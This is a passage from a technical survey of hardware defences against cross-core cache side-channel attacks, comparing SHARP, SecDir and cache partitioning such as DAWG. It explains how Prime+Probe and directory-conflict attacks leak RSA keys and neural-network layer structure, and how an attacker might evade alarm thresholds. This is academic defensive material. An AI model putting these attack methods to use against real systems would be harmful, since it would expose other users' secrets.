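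Other rules favour certain kinds of data. Shimizu, Townley and colleagues (2019), in *EA-PLRU*, designed one for Intel processors that keeps enclave lines in the cache for longer. Enclaves are protected parts of a program that even the operating system cannot read. The rule favours their data because the processor encrypts it whenever it leaves the caches, and decrypting it added about 100 cycles to each miss on the machine they measured.

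EA-PLRU modifies pseudo-LRU, a common approximation of least recently used replacement that stores a small tree of bits for each set. In a four-way set, one bit points to the pair of lines that was used less recently, and another bit selects a line within that pair. EA-PLRU changes only the choice within the pair. If just one of the two lines belongs to an enclave, EA-PLRU evicts the non-enclave line, even if that line was used more recently.

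Because this can slow down other programs too much, EA-PLRU applies the preference at random, for example in one eviction out of eight, and otherwise follows the usual rule. Shimizu and colleagues estimate an average performance gain of about 3%. They add that the randomness hinders attacks that rely on predicting exactly which line the cache will evict. EA-PLRU is a much narrower defence than SHARP. It doesn't check whether another core has a private copy, and an attacker running its own enclave gets the same preference as the victim.

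Chaudhuri points out that SHARP can't guarantee that one core will never remove another's private copies, because Step 3 evicts a line at random. Chaudhuri traces the problem to the fact that SHARP, like ordinary policies, has to evict a line from the same set as the new one. The private caches together are smaller than the shared cache, so there is always some line that no core holds privately, but it may be in a different set. *How Sharp is SHARP ?* calls the proposal elegant but argues that it left several subtle issues unanswered.

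Chaudhuri's alternative, the Zero Inclusion Victim cache, uses these other sets. If the line due for eviction has a private copy, the hardware moves it to a set that contains a line without one, evicts that line instead, and records the new location in the directory. In the example with three attacking threads, core 3's request might move V to another set, but core 0 would keep its private copy. The extra records take up less than 6% of the shared cache's capacity. Accessing a moved line takes one to three cycles longer, which Chaudhuri considers too small a difference for an attacker to detect. But Chaudhuri evaluates only performance and leaves the security analysis to future work.

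## What does SHARP cost, and what does it leave open?

SHARP overrides the ordinary replacement policy whenever that policy would evict a line that another core is using. The ordinary policy is meant to make programs fast, so overriding it could easily slow them down. In simulations with 2 to 16 cores, Yan found almost no change in average speed. Individual programs sped up or slowed down more, and SHARP performed worse in a separate simulation with newer replacement policies.

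### Speed in simulation

Yan mainly measured instructions completed per clock cycle (IPC) and shared-cache misses per thousand instructions (MPKI). The test programs came from SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection of single-threaded programs, and PARSEC, a collection of multi-threaded ones. The baseline was pseudo-LRU replacement.

Yan ran nine pairs of SPEC programs on two cores for a billion cycles each. The versions of SHARP that query the private caches ran at about the same speed as the baseline, and some small programs ran faster. One pair combined povray, whose data fits in its private caches, with mcf, whose data is too big for the shared cache. Under the ordinary policy, mcf took over the shared cache. SHARP let povray keep a few ways and run faster, and mcf hardly slowed down because it was already missing so often.

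The version that relies on core valid bits alone did worse. Its stale bits made programs evict their own useful lines, and two programs, astar and perlbench, lost a substantial amount of speed. (Some of the relative increases in misses look worse than they are. The MPKI of one program, dealII, rose more than fifteenfold, but only from 0.025 to 0.392.)

On eight cores, with four copies of each program, SHARP4 raised average IPC by 3% to 4%. This time the mix of povray and mcf got slower, while h264ref and perlbench got faster. In the mix of libquantum and sjeng, libquantum's IPC fell, but the average rose because sjeng gained more than libquantum lost.

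The clearest loss was in canneal, a PARSEC program that ran 6% slower on four cores. Its threads constantly use data that other threads have brought into the cache. Once a second thread reads a line, two cores hold private copies of it, and neither can evict it in SHARP's first two steps. SHARP has to evict other lines instead, which the program may need sooner. Canneal is especially sensitive to this because its data is so large. In the 16-core tests, its baseline MPKI was 5.18, while every other PARSEC program was below 1. It also slowed down in those tests, although the average across all the programs barely changed.

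Sharing increased cache misses in another program, ferret, but slightly reduced them in fluidanimate. In principle, a thread could also get stuck with a single way of a set and keep evicting its own line. Yan expects this to be rare and temporary, because it happens only when busy lines from many cores fall into the same set at once.

None of the test programs is a neural network. A network that splits each multiplication among several threads would probably share a lot of data between cores, as canneal does, so the average result may not predict that network's speed well.

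### Newer replacement policies

In *Fooling the Sense of Cross-core Last-level Cache Eviction based Attacker*, Panda simulated SHARP on top of SHiP++ and Hawkeye, two of the best policies from a 2017 competition. Performance fell by 1.7% on average and by 5.1% in the worst case. The largest gain was 1.8%.

Both policies give every line a number that predicts how long it will be until its next use. In SHiP++ the number runs from 0 (soon) to 3 (not for a long time), and the cache evicts a line marked 3. If there isn't one, it raises the numbers in the set until there is. Suppose a set contains one line marked 3, which another core has in its private cache, and all the other lines are marked 0. Without SHARP, the policy would evict the line marked 3 and leave the other numbers unchanged. SHARP has to skip that line, so the policy raises the others from 0 to 3. The cache can then no longer distinguish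 the useful lines from the useless one, and it evicts some useful lines too early. Least-recently-used replacement avoids this problem because skipping a line doesn't change the order of the others.

Panda also simulated main memory in more detail. Yan gave every memory access the same delay, whereas in Panda's simulation extra misses could slow one another down.

Panda was proposing a rival to SHARP, so the comparison isn't neutral. The rival, BITP, allows the eviction but immediately fetches the line back into the victim's caches. One of Panda's figures is also odd. SHARP supposedly slowed 42% of the program mixes by more than 4.7%, although the worst loss was 5.1%. Those mixes would all have to fall within that narrow range, and the rest would have to speed up on average to bring the overall loss down to 1.7%. The explanation of why SHARP suits these policies badly is more convincing than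 the exact size of the loss. With least-recently-used replacement, Panda found little difference between SHARP and BITP.

Panda's results support SHARP's security. Panda simulated attacks, including Prime+Probe against the Poppler library, which Yan's tests left out, and reports that SHARP and BITP were equally effective. The paper gives detailed results only for BITP, which reduced the share of the victim's sensitive accesses that the attacker detected from 77–91% to 4–11%.

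Panda adds that moving a program between cores can interfere with SHARP, which identifies programs only by their cores. When a program moves, its private copies stay behind on the old core, and the next program on that core could evict them from the shared cache in Step 2.

### False alarms

SHARP raises an alarm when it can't evict a line without risking another core's private copy. To set the threshold, Yan counted the alarms that harmless programs caused, using nine SPEC mixes on eight cores and 11 PARSEC programs on 16 cores. The table shows the highest count on any one core in a billion cycles, which is 0.4 seconds on the simulated machine.

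| Programs | Core valid bits only | SHARP1 | SHARP2 | SHARP3 | SHARP4 | Unlimited queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libquantum and sjeng | 1,618,715 | 4,747 | 2,033 | 1,820 | 1,403 | 1,460 |
| gobmk and mcf | 549,976 | 10,001 | 1,160 | 1,426 | 1,045 | 687 |
| canneal | 153,165 | 1,192 | 39 | 43 | 37 | 37 |
| ferret | 91,443 | 2,097 | 102 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| blackscholes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
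| Highest of all 20 workloads | 1,618,715 | 10,001 | 2,033 | 1,820 | 1,403 | 1,460 |

A practical attack evicts the victim's line every 2,000 to 10,000 cycles, or 100,000 to 500,000 times in a billion cycles. With core valid bits alone, libquantum and sjeng caused over 1.6 million alarms, so no threshold could separate them from an attacker. One query per eviction was enough to reduce the highest count to about 10,000, and SHARP4 reduced it to 1,403. The remaining alarms mostly come from workload mixes in which several copies of a memory-intensive program fill many sets and evict lines that a smaller program is using.

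Yan therefore recommends SHARP4 with a threshold of 2,000 alarms per billion cycles. This leaves a fairly thin margin for a threshold based on 20 workloads. A harmless mix that caused 43% more alarms than libquantum and sjeng would reach it, and cloud servers run a much wider range of programs than these workloads include.

Yan leaves it to the operating system to decide what to do when a core reaches the threshold. Stopping the program on that core would be risky, because SHARP counts an alarm against the core that requested the new line. An attacker with threads on several cores could fill a set with lines that those cores hold privately. If an innocent program then loaded a line into that set, SHARP would count the alarm against the innocent program's core.

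### The threshold dilemma

According to Yan, *How Sharp is SHARP ?*, a 2019 workshop paper by Kumar, Panda and two colleagues, points out that the threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, the system will mistake harmless programs for attacks, but if it is too high, an attacker can slow down to stay below it.

Yan accepts that a threshold can't close the leak but replies that it limits the rate. Suppose the system tolerates T alarms in every W cycles, and each one gives the attacker at most one bit of information. The attacker then gets at most

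T / W

bits per cycle. With 2,000 alarms per billion cycles and a 2 GHz processor, this is 4,000 bits per second. Step 3 chooses the line at random, so in a 16-way set only one alarm in 16 will remove the line that the attacker wants. The average rate is therefore at most

T / (W × 16),

or 250 bits per second. (The simulated machine runs at 2.5 GHz, which would raise the two figures to 5,000 and about 310.) Yan compares this with 200,000 to 1,000,000 bits per second for a practical attack on an ordinary shared cache.

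The formula leaves out two details of the design that could help an attacker. SHARP counts alarms separately for each core, so an attacker whose threads took turns requesting the new line could use up each core's allowance. With three cores, this could triple the limit. The limit is also an average over a billion cycles, so an attacker could use nearly the whole allowance in a short burst while the victim was doing something worth observing, then wait for the next period.

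### What the limit allows against a neural network

Yan and colleagues list SHARP among the hardware designs that could mitigate their Cache Telepathy attack, but they report no test of it. Their recordings still allow a rough comparison. The arithmetic below, which appears in neither source, combines Yan's threshold for a simulated chip with timings from a real Xeon processor, so it gives only an idea of the scale.

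A limit of 2,000 alarms per billion cycles allows one forced eviction every 500,000 cycles. In a 16-way set, the attacker would remove a particular line once every 8 million cycles on average, which is too slow for an attack on GnuPG. Yan's attacker checked the squaring and multiplication functions every 5,000 cycles, so it would get one useful observation for every 1,600 it had before.

Matrix multiplication is much slower. In Yan and colleagues' published recording, each call to the packing routine oncopy, together with the arithmetic after it, took about 900,000 cycles (450 checks of 2,000 cycles each).

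The two later calls to itcopy took about 6 million cycles each, again including the arithmetic. At the average rate that SHARP allows, the attacker would get about one useful observation per nine calls to oncopy. That is too few observations to count the calls in a single run, though SHARP protects GnuPG by a far larger margin.

The attacker can also send the network more queries and could combine observations from different runs, because a network with a fixed structure goes through the same loops each time. A hundred runs would give about 11 observations per oncopy call. Repetition could also help against an encryption key, but the attacker would have to align the runs to within a few thousand cycles, whereas an error of 100,000 cycles might not matter for the neural network. A leak of 250 bits per second is therefore less reassuring for a network's structure than for a key.

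This attack would still be difficult. The attacker would need threads on at least three cores, would have to work out which line each random eviction removed, and would have to cope with runs of slightly different lengths. Faster arithmetic would also make the calls harder to count. With the block sizes on this machine, the arithmetic after one full oncopy call consists of

512 × 256 × 24 ≈ 3.1 million

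multiplications and as many additions. The recorded timing works out at about 3.5 of each per cycle. A processor that managed 16 per cycle would finish in about 200,000 cycles, less than half the minimum time between forced evictions. Smaller layers would also take less time.

### Passive attacks

The alarm limit applies only to attackers who force evictions from another core's private cache. Yan acknowledges three kinds of leak that don't require such evictions.

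SHARP does not hide the victim's first use of a line, because until then the victim has no private copy to protect. An attacker who shares the line can repeatedly load it, time the load and evict it again. SHARP allows the eviction because only the attacker's core holds the line. When a load is unexpectedly fast, the attacker knows the victim has used the line. After that, SHARP protects the victim's copy, and the attacker learns nothing more from the line.

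A single observation like this can still help an attacker. For example, detecting the first call to the standard math library would help distinguish sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent from ReLU. Yan suggests that programs load all their sensitive lines in advance, so that the first access no longer depends on the secret.

SHARP also doesn't prevent cache-collision attacks, in which the attacker only times the victim's whole computation. To stop them, Yan proposes rewriting the program or using another hardware design, the Random Fill Cache.

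The remaining leak occurs when a victim's own activity pushes a line out of its private caches, which Yan calls a self-conflict. SHARP can then evict the line from the shared cache too, because no core would lose a private copy. Yan thinks this would be very hard to exploit if the victim's code and data fit in its private caches. The attacker can't control when the line leaves, and can at best learn that it has left, not when the victim last used it. But Yan concedes that programs whose data far exceeds their private caches may leak useful information.

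### Does matrix multiplication push out its own code?

Large matrix multiplications use far more data than a private cache can hold. On Yan and colleagues' machine, a full packed block is about four times the size of the second-level cache, and the arithmetic routine reads the whole block after each call to oncopy. This probably evicts oncopy's code from the second-level cache before the program calls it again.

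The packing and arithmetic loops could well stay in the first-level cache throughout the multiplication. They are short, and the machine has separate 32-kilobyte first-level caches for instructions and data, so the matrix data doesn't compete directly with the code. If the loops do stay there, SHARP would continue to protect them.

This depends on whether the private second-level cache is inclusive, meaning that it must hold a copy of everything in the first-level caches. In Panda's simulated processor it is, so when it evicts a line of code to make room for matrix data, the first-level copy is removed too. On a processor like this, a large multiplication could repeatedly evict its own packing code.

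SHARP4's rules would then let a single attacking thread recover the signal without raising an alarm. Consider a 16-way set that contains V, a line of oncopy's code, and 15 of the attacker's lines:

1. The matrix data pushes V out of the victim's private caches. The shared cache receives no notice of this, so V's core valid bit stays set.
2. The attacker requests another line. Its own 15 lines also have their bits set, even though its private cache may no longer hold them all, so Step 1 finds nothing to evict.
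3. In Step 2, SHARP4 queries the victim's core about V, the oldest line in the set. The core no longer has a copy, so SHARP4 evicts V.
4. The next call to oncopy has to fetch V from main memory, and the attacker can detect this as in an ordinary attack.

The version without queries would be safer here, because it would rely on V's stale bit, skip V, and evict one of the attacker's lines instead. The queries prevent most false alarms and make Step 3 harder to reach, but they also let the shared cache detect when a line has lost its protection.

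Yan didn't test this case, since both simulated attacks watched small pieces of code that stayed in the victim's private cache. The suggested remedy is to change the program so that secret-dependent accesses stay within the private caches. For matrix multiplication, this could mean using smaller blocks, though the rest of the matrices would still pass through the cache.

Even if the packing code stays in the first-level cache during a multiplication, other code that the framework runs between layers might evict it. The attacker would then see the first call to the packing code in each layer but none of the later ones, which could reveal the number of layers but not their dimensions.

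### Leaks through the replacement order

A replacement policy has to keep some record of past accesses, and this record can leak information even when the victim's line stays in the cache. Xiong and Szefer demonstrated this in *Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States* (2019) with two cooperating programs, a sender and a receiver.

In an eight-way set, the receiver reads lines 0 to 7 in order, which makes line 0 the least recently used. To send a 1, the sender reads line 0, which is already in the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then reads a new line, and the cache evicts the least recently used line, which is line 1 if the sender read line 0 and line 0 if it did not. The receiver times a read of line 0 to learn the bit.

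Pseudo-LRU makes this less predictable because it keeps only a rough record of the order. In one simulation that started from a random order, the cache evicted line 0 only 50% of the time after one pass through the lines, but 99% of the time after three. On real Intel and AMD processors, the method transmitted up to 600,000 bits per second through one cache set.

Xiong and Szefer focused on the first-level cache, so their two programs had to share a core, where SHARP offers no protection. They note that the shared cache can leak in a similar way, but only when the sender's access misses in the private caches. If SHARP keeps the victim's line in its private cache, using that line doesn't change the order in the shared cache.

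*RELOAD+REFRESH* (2020) describes an attack of this kind that tracks a victim's accesses without forcing evictions of its data. The attack is meant to evade systems that detect cache attacks from forced evictions, and SHARP's alarm also depends on them. However, an earlier version of the paper, *RELOAD+REFRESH* (2019), explains that the attack uses shared memory and the clflush instruction to put the lines into the required order. SHARP blocks clflush on shared library code, so the published attack shouldn't work on those lines.

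This protection would also be weaker if the packing code had left the victim's private caches. The victim's next access to that code would then reach the shared cache and make the code's line the newest in its set. Because SHARP follows the ordinary replacement order in its first two steps, an attacker might be able to detect the change by seeing which line the cache evicted next.

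## What happens when the shared cache is not inclusive?

SHARP assumes an inclusive shared cache, but server processors have moved away from that design to save space. Attacks between cores still work on these processors, although the change once seemed likely to end them without any special defence. They work because the chip must still track every line in every private cache, and the table that does this can fill up.

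### Why designers gave up inclusion

An inclusive shared cache holds a copy of every line in the private caches. These copies take up little of the shared cache when the private caches are small. According to Intel, each core in its Xeon E5 v4 server processors had a 256-kilobyte second-level cache and 2.5 megabytes of shared cache, so the copies filled at most a tenth of the shared cache.

Chips with more cores benefit from larger private caches because the slices of the shared cache are spread across the chip, and a core waits longer for data from a distant slice. In the Xeon Scalable family, each core had a 1-megabyte second-level cache and 1.375 megabytes of shared cache. In an inclusive design with these sizes, copies of data from the second-level caches could have filled 73% of the shared cache.

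An exclusive shared cache, like AMD's, does not hold lines that are also in a private cache. Intel chose a non-inclusive cache, which may or may not hold such lines. On these Intel chips, a line from main memory normally goes straight into the core's private cache and reaches the shared cache only when the private cache evicts it.

A non-inclusive shared cache defeats the usual form of Prime+Probe, because an attacker who fills a set of the shared cache can't evict a line that is only in the victim's private cache.

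Flush+Reload still works if the attacker and victim share memory. In Yan's test on a non-inclusive Intel processor, a reload took fewer than 250 cycles if the victim had used the cache line and about 350 if it hadn't.

### A table that has to include everything

When several cores hold copies of a line and one of them changes it, the others must discard their copies. The directory records which cores hold copies. In an inclusive cache, the hardware can keep this record beside the line in the shared cache. In a non-inclusive cache, some lines are only in private caches, so the directory needs additional entries for them. Yan calls these additional entries the extended directory, and the entries for lines in the shared cache the traditional directory.

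Like a cache, the directory is divided into sets and ways, and a new entry in a full set displaces an old one. The chip must keep a record of every line in a private cache, so when it deletes an entry, it also removes the line from the private cache. The core using that line loses it because of a conflict in a shared structure, as it would with an inclusive cache. *Attack Directories, Not Caches* (Yan, Sprabery and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this.

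Such conflicts are hard to avoid. Each core's second-level cache might hold 16 lines that all need entries in the same directory set. If the attacker controls every core but the victim's, the victim can be sure of keeping one entry only if

directory ways > private ways × (cores − 1) + shared ways.

With eight cores, 16 private ways and 11 shared ways, the right-hand side is 16 × 7 + 11 = 123. With 28 cores it is 443. A directory with that many ways would be slow and use too much power and chip area. Adding cores therefore makes the attack easier.

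### The directory in Skylake-X

Yan used timing to work out the directory's layout in an eight-core Skylake-X processor, the Intel Core i7-7820X. The test program loaded one line, read other lines that mapped to the same set and slice, then timed a second access to the first line.

The second-level cache has 16 ways, so the line should have stayed there until the program had read 16 competing lines, but it left after 12. The second-level cache and one slice of the shared cache have 27 ways in total, but the line left the chip after 21 reads. When Yan spread the competing lines over several slices, the line stayed in the second-level cache until the program had read the expected 16. Evidently, some other structure with fewer ways, divided into the same slices, was filling up.

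Yan then put the original line and the competing lines on different cores. Again, 12 competing lines pushed the original out of the other core's private cache, and 21 pushed it out to main memory. Competing lines spread over several slices never removed the original line from the private cache.

From these results, Yan inferred that each directory set has 21 ways. Up to 12 can track lines held only in private caches and 11 track lines in the shared cache, so two must be usable for either. Intel may have built the directory somewhat differently, but the attack depends only on the conflicts, which Yan measured directly.

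An attacker can succeed with 12 lines because of the unusual way Skylake-X handles a full extended directory. The chip moves an entry to the traditional directory, where every entry must have its line in the shared cache. It therefore copies the line into the shared cache and removes it from the victim's private cache. Yan considers this removal unnecessary and suggests letting the traditional directory hold entries without data. That would stop the 12-line attack, but an attacker could still overfill both parts of the directory.

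Finding the competing lines was also harder than on an inclusive cache. The older timing method fails here because some of the attacker's lines stay in its private cache and never compete. Yan's program evicted those lines by reading others that mapped to the same set in the second-level cache but to a different set in the shared cache.

### Reading an RSA key through the directory

Yan attacked GnuPG 1.4.13, the same version as in the SHARP tests, but on a real processor. For Prime+Probe, the attacker fills the extended directory's 12 ways with entries for its own lines and waits 500 cycles. If the victim calls the multiplication function in that time, the function's entry displaces one of the attacker's, and the line for the displaced entry moves from the attacker's private cache to the shared cache. Reading the 12 lines then takes about 230 cycles instead of 160.

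The attacker watched only multiplications and worked out the number of squarings from the gaps between them. One published recording of 400 checks yields 14 bits of the key. Most errors arose because reading the 12 lines once doesn't always evict the target, so some multiplications appeared to last longer than they did. Yan had to read the lines 14 times to be certain of evicting it, which would have made each check much slower.

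Evict+Reload is harder because the directory is more likely to keep entries for lines that several cores have used, which in this attack include the target. Yan's attacker used three threads. Two kept reading the same competing lines so that the directory would give those lines equal priority, while the main thread evicted the target from its own private cache so that the target no longer counted as shared. A recording of 100 checks yields 16 bits.

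These recordings show that the leak exists on a non-inclusive cache. They are weaker evidence of how reliably an attacker could recover a whole key, since Yan gives no overall error rate. Prime+Probe would be fast enough to use against a neural network, because it checked the directory about every 700 cycles, while Cache Telepathy needed to check its lines of library code only every 2,000 cycles. But Yan tested the directory attacks only on RSA.

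Results for other makers' chips are mixed. Yan found no directory conflicts on two AMD processors, an FX-8320 and a Ryzen 1700. These processors may query all the cores instead of using a directory, or they may have a central directory with enough ways to avoid conflicts. Either design could be slow, and on the Ryzen, fetching a line from a core in the other group of four took about as long as fetching it from main memory. However, the later ZenLeak paper reports leakage between cores on AMD's Zen chips. *Attack Directories on ARM big.LITTLE Processors* describes an attack on the directory in ARM chips that combine fast cores with energy-saving ones. The attack causes evictions even between the two groups of cores.

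### SecDir gives each core its own entries

One obvious defence is to divide the directory's ways among the cores, but a 28-core chip has more cores than ways. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *SecDir*, instead keep most of the directory shared and add a small private directory for each core, which takes entries that the shared part has no room for. (They call it a Victim Directory, after the "victim cache", a hardware term for a store of evicted items. The name has nothing to do with the attacked program.)

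An entry moves through SecDir as follows:

1. A core loads a line from main memory into its private cache, and the line's entry goes into the extended directory.
2. If the entry loses its place there, it moves to the traditional directory.
3. If it loses its place there too, an ordinary directory would delete it and remove the line from every cache. SecDir does this only if no private cache holds the line. Otherwise, it moves the entry to the private directory of every core that has a copy, and those cores keep their copies.
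4. If a core's second-level cache later evicts the line, the line goes to the shared cache and its entry returns to the traditional directory. If the core's private directory overflows, SecDir deletes an entry and the core loses that line.

An attacker can fill the whole shared part of the directory, but it can't put anything in the victim's private directory, so only the victim's own entries can cause an overflow there. SecDir makes such overflows unlikely by giving each core's private directory as many entries as the core's second-level cache has lines, which is 16,384 on the simulated machine.

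A private directory may have enough space in total even though a particular set is full. SecDir therefore gives every entry two possible sets, chosen by different formulas. If both are full, the new entry displaces an existing one, which moves to its other set and may displace another in turn. After eight such moves, SecDir deletes an entry. In tests where programs relied entirely on their private directories, this reduced deletions by an average of 18% for mixes of SPEC programs and 41% for PARSEC programs.

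### What SecDir costs

SecDir makes room for the private directories by reducing the extended directory from 12 ways to eight. A shared entry needs one bit per core to record which cores have the line, but a private entry doesn't need these bits because its location identifies the core. With Yan's parameters, a shared entry takes 38 bits on an eight-core chip and a private one takes 33, so the saving is small. On a 44-core chip, a shared entry takes 74 bits, and removing four ways frees enough space for all the private directories.

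The eight-core version needs some extra storage. Yan gives these figures for each slice:

| Part | Skylake-X | SecDir |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional directory | 107.25 KB | 107.25 KB |
| Extended directory | 114 KB | 76 KB |
| Private directories | None | 66.5 KB |
| Total storage | 221.25 KB | 249.75 KB |
| Total chip area | 0.167 mm² | 0.194 mm² |

SecDir increases the directory's storage by 12.9% and its area by 16.2%. The additional 28.5 kilobytes is only about 1% of the second-level and shared cache that each core contributes.

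In simulation, SecDir barely changed the average speed of SPEC or PARSEC programs, because two effects roughly cancelled out. It adds two to seven cycles to a request that goes to main memory, since the hardware checks the private directories first. But ordinary programs also have directory conflicts, and SecDir lets them keep lines they would otherwise have to fetch again. Second-level cache misses fell by an average of 11.4% for the SPEC mixes and 7% for PARSEC.

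### How far the protection reaches

Yan tested SecDir's security with AES encryption, which in older software looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key. To simulate an attacker filling the shared part of the directory, Yan switched that part off completely. The program loaded each of the 16 lines of one table from main memory once, and every later access hit in its private caches.

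This was a severe test of the private directory, but the target was only 16 lines, or one kilobyte. Like SHARP, SecDir doesn't protect lines that the victim's own data pushes out of its private caches, so large matrix multiplications may still expose some of their activity.

Timing differences in the directory are another problem for multithreaded programs. When one thread changes a line that another thread's core holds, the hardware has to consult the directory. The operation normally takes about 100 cycles, but it takes about seven more if the line's entry is in a private directory. An attacker could deliberately move entries there and look for the delay. Yan proposes slowing the shared directory's replies by the same amount, but did not build or test this.

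### Which processors are inclusive?

| Processor | Second-level cache per core | Shared cache per core | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E5 v4 (server) | 256 KB | 2.5 MB | Inclusive |
| Intel Skylake-S (desktop) | 256 KB | 2 MB | Inclusive |
| Intel Skylake-X and first Xeon Scalable | 1 MB | 1.375 MB | Non-inclusive |
| AMD Zen, first generation | 512 KB | 2 MB | Non-inclusive |

The Xeon figures come from Intel and the others from Yan. AMD itself calls its design exclusive.

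Intel's newer server chips are very unlikely to have returned to inclusion. Intel's overview of its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable family lists 1.25 megabytes of second-level cache and 1.5 megabytes of shared cache per core for a third-generation model. In an inclusive design, copies of the second-level cache's contents could fill 83% of that shared cache. Chips and Cheese's *a look into intel xeon 6s memory* describes a more recent server chip with 120 shared-cache slices, each accompanied by a snoop filter, Intel's name for this kind of directory. An inclusive cache could keep the same information beside its own lines instead of in a separate filter.

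Desktop chips are harder to generalise about. Skylake-S dates from 2015, so its inclusive cache says little about the desktop processors on sale now.

SHARP changes the hardware, so it can't be added to an existing chip. Its published form would suit a new processor with an inclusive cache, but the main server lines no longer use inclusive caches. Its restriction on clflush would still be useful, and the SecDir paper relies on the same measure to stop flush-based attacks.

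A designer could also apply SHARP's replacement rule to the directory, first deleting entries for lines that no private cache holds, then entries for the requesting core's own lines. But privately held lines could fill a larger share of the average set, leaving fewer entries that the rule could delete without affecting a private cache. On the inclusive machine that Yan simulated for SHARP, they could fill two to three of the 16 ways. Skylake-X has one directory slice with 2,048 sets for each core's 16,384 second-level lines, so those lines could fill an average of eight of the 21 ways. Harmless programs would probably trigger random evictions and alarms more often, making the alarm threshold even harder to choose.

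### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation in Intel's Latest ISA* (2025) explains that Prime+Probe still has to target the directory on chips with non-inclusive caches, because the victim's accesses affect only its private cache. The paper exploits a newer Intel instruction that serves as a hint to move a line from a private cache to a more distant one. In 2019, Yan had to read extra lines to push lines from the second-level cache to the shared cache, because Intel's instruction set had no instruction for it.

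Defences can also interfere with each other. *Shield Bash* (2025) describes how an attacker can defeat a protection that disguises timing by abusing another protection in the hardware that keeps cached copies consistent. SecDir's proposed delays also disguise timing, so a designer would need to test them together with the chip's other defences.

Some of this traffic stays visible even if the directory never evicts another core's entries. If two programs share a line that both can write to, a write by one invalidates the other's copy and slows the other program's next access to the line. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) lists this among the leaks that defences must address, and proposes a cache that strictly separates programs but lets them share writable data.

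## What does dividing the cache between programs achieve, and what does it cost?

SHARP and SecDir let programs compete for the shared cache and protect only the copies in private caches. Partitioning removes the competition by reserving part of the shared cache for each security domain (a program or a group of programs that trust one another). If each domain can put lines only in its own part, an attacker can't evict the victim's lines and the victim can't evict the attacker's, so Prime+Probe gives the same result whatever the victim does.

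Unlike SHARP, strict partitioning would also protect packing code that a large matrix multiplication has pushed out of the victim's private caches. The victim would fetch the code again into its own partition without changing the attacker's. Fixed partitions also close the occupancy channel, because the space available to the attacker no longer depends on how much the victim uses.

The price is that a program can't use space that other programs leave idle.

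### Sixteen ways for eight domains

Way partitioning gives each domain certain ways in every set. In a 16-way, 16-megabyte cache, each way holds 1 megabyte, so eight domains with equal shares get two ways, or 2 megabytes, each. A program that needs 5 megabytes has to keep fetching data from main memory, even if the other seven domains are idle.

Having fewer ways also causes conflicts. Suppose a program cycles through three lines that map to the same set. All three fit in 16 ways. With two ways and least-recently-used replacement, each new line evicts the one the program needs next, so every access misses.

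With 16 domains, each gets a single way, leaving none for a 17th. The operating system can make domains take turns using the same ways, but it has to flush those ways at every switch. *Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) points out that 64 to 128 cores can share a server's cache, and that a browser that isolates web pages from one another may start 50 to 100 processes.

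Many programs run well with 2 megabytes of cache. *Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) simulated 36 SPEC benchmarks, and with 2 megabytes, 28 of them reached at least 90% of their speed with 8 megabytes. However, in four mixes of eight programs, the programs ran 7% to 12% faster on average with an undivided 16-megabyte cache than with fixed parts of 2 megabytes each. These simulations divided the cache by sets, so the difference comes from having less space, not fewer ways.

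### Why Intel's version is not enough

Many Intel processors can already divide the shared cache by ways, using a feature called Cache Allocation Technology (CAT). Intel built it to manage performance. If a program uses a lot of cache, an administrator can restrict it to a few ways so that it doesn't evict other programs' data.

*DAWG* (Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) explains why CAT doesn't provide security. CAT limits only where a program can place new lines. A program can still hit on a line in another program's ways, and can still flush it. Flush+Reload therefore still works on shared library code, even when the line is in the victim's own ways. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of memory attacks, describes CAT as minimising interference between trusted and untrusted processes, which is fair for evictions but not for hits.

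CAT also leaves the replacement order shared. For example, in a four-way set with pseudo-LRU replacement, CAT might let the attacker fill ways 1 to 3 and the victim fill only way 4. The first replacement bit points to the less recently used pair of ways.

1. The attacker reads line A in way 1, then line B in way 2. The first bit now points to ways 3 and 4.
2. The victim may or may not use its line in way 4. If it does, and the access reaches the shared cache, the bit changes to point to ways 1 and 2.
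3. The attacker loads a new line. If the bit still points to ways 3 and 4, the cache evicts the attacker's line in way 3, because way 4 is off limits. If the bit has changed, the cache evicts A.
4. The attacker times a read of A. A miss means that the victim used its line.

Neither program has evicted the other's data, but the attacker has still learned what the victim did.

### How DAWG separates hits as well

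DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard) gives each domain two lists of ways, one of those where it can place lines and one of those where it can find them. Every memory access carries its domain's number. The cache compares the address with the lines in all the ways, as usual, but ignores a match in a way that isn't on the domain's second list. This adds one logic gate to the path of every hit, and Kiriansky and colleagues expect designers to be able to add it without lowering the clock speed.

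If the attacker and victim both use a line of OpenBLAS, the cache now holds two copies, one in each domain's ways. The attacker's flush removes only the attacker's copy. The attacker's next read goes to main memory, so it is slow whether or not the victim has used the line.

DAWG separates the replacement order by using a fixed value in place of any bit that covers ways outside the domain. In the four-way example, the victim's access to way 4 could no longer affect which of the attacker's lines the cache evicts.

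| What an attacker can do | Undivided cache | CAT | DAWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict the victim's line by filling the set | Yes | No | No |
| Get a hit on a line that the victim loaded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flush the victim's copy of a shared line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detect the victim's effect on the replacement order | Yes | Yes | No |

The operating system can move a way from one domain to another. It first stops the old domain from placing lines there, then flushes the way, then stops the old domain from getting hits in it. It also resets the replacement bits before the new domain takes over, so that nothing about the old domain's activity remains.

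Duplicate copies are safe only while nobody changes them, because a write to one would leave the other out of date. DAWG therefore relies on the operating system to prevent domains from sharing writable pages, though they can still share copy-on-write pages.

Kiriansky and colleagues also describe an attack that no partition can stop. An attacker sends the victim a request that leaves certain lines in the victim's own part of the cache, then times the reply to a second request that may use the same lines. To prevent this, the victim could make every reply take as long as the slowest possible one, or clear its cache between requests. DAWG also doesn't cover competition for memory bandwidth or for the connections between cores. On a chip with a non-inclusive cache, the designer would also have to partition the directory.

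### The measured slowdown

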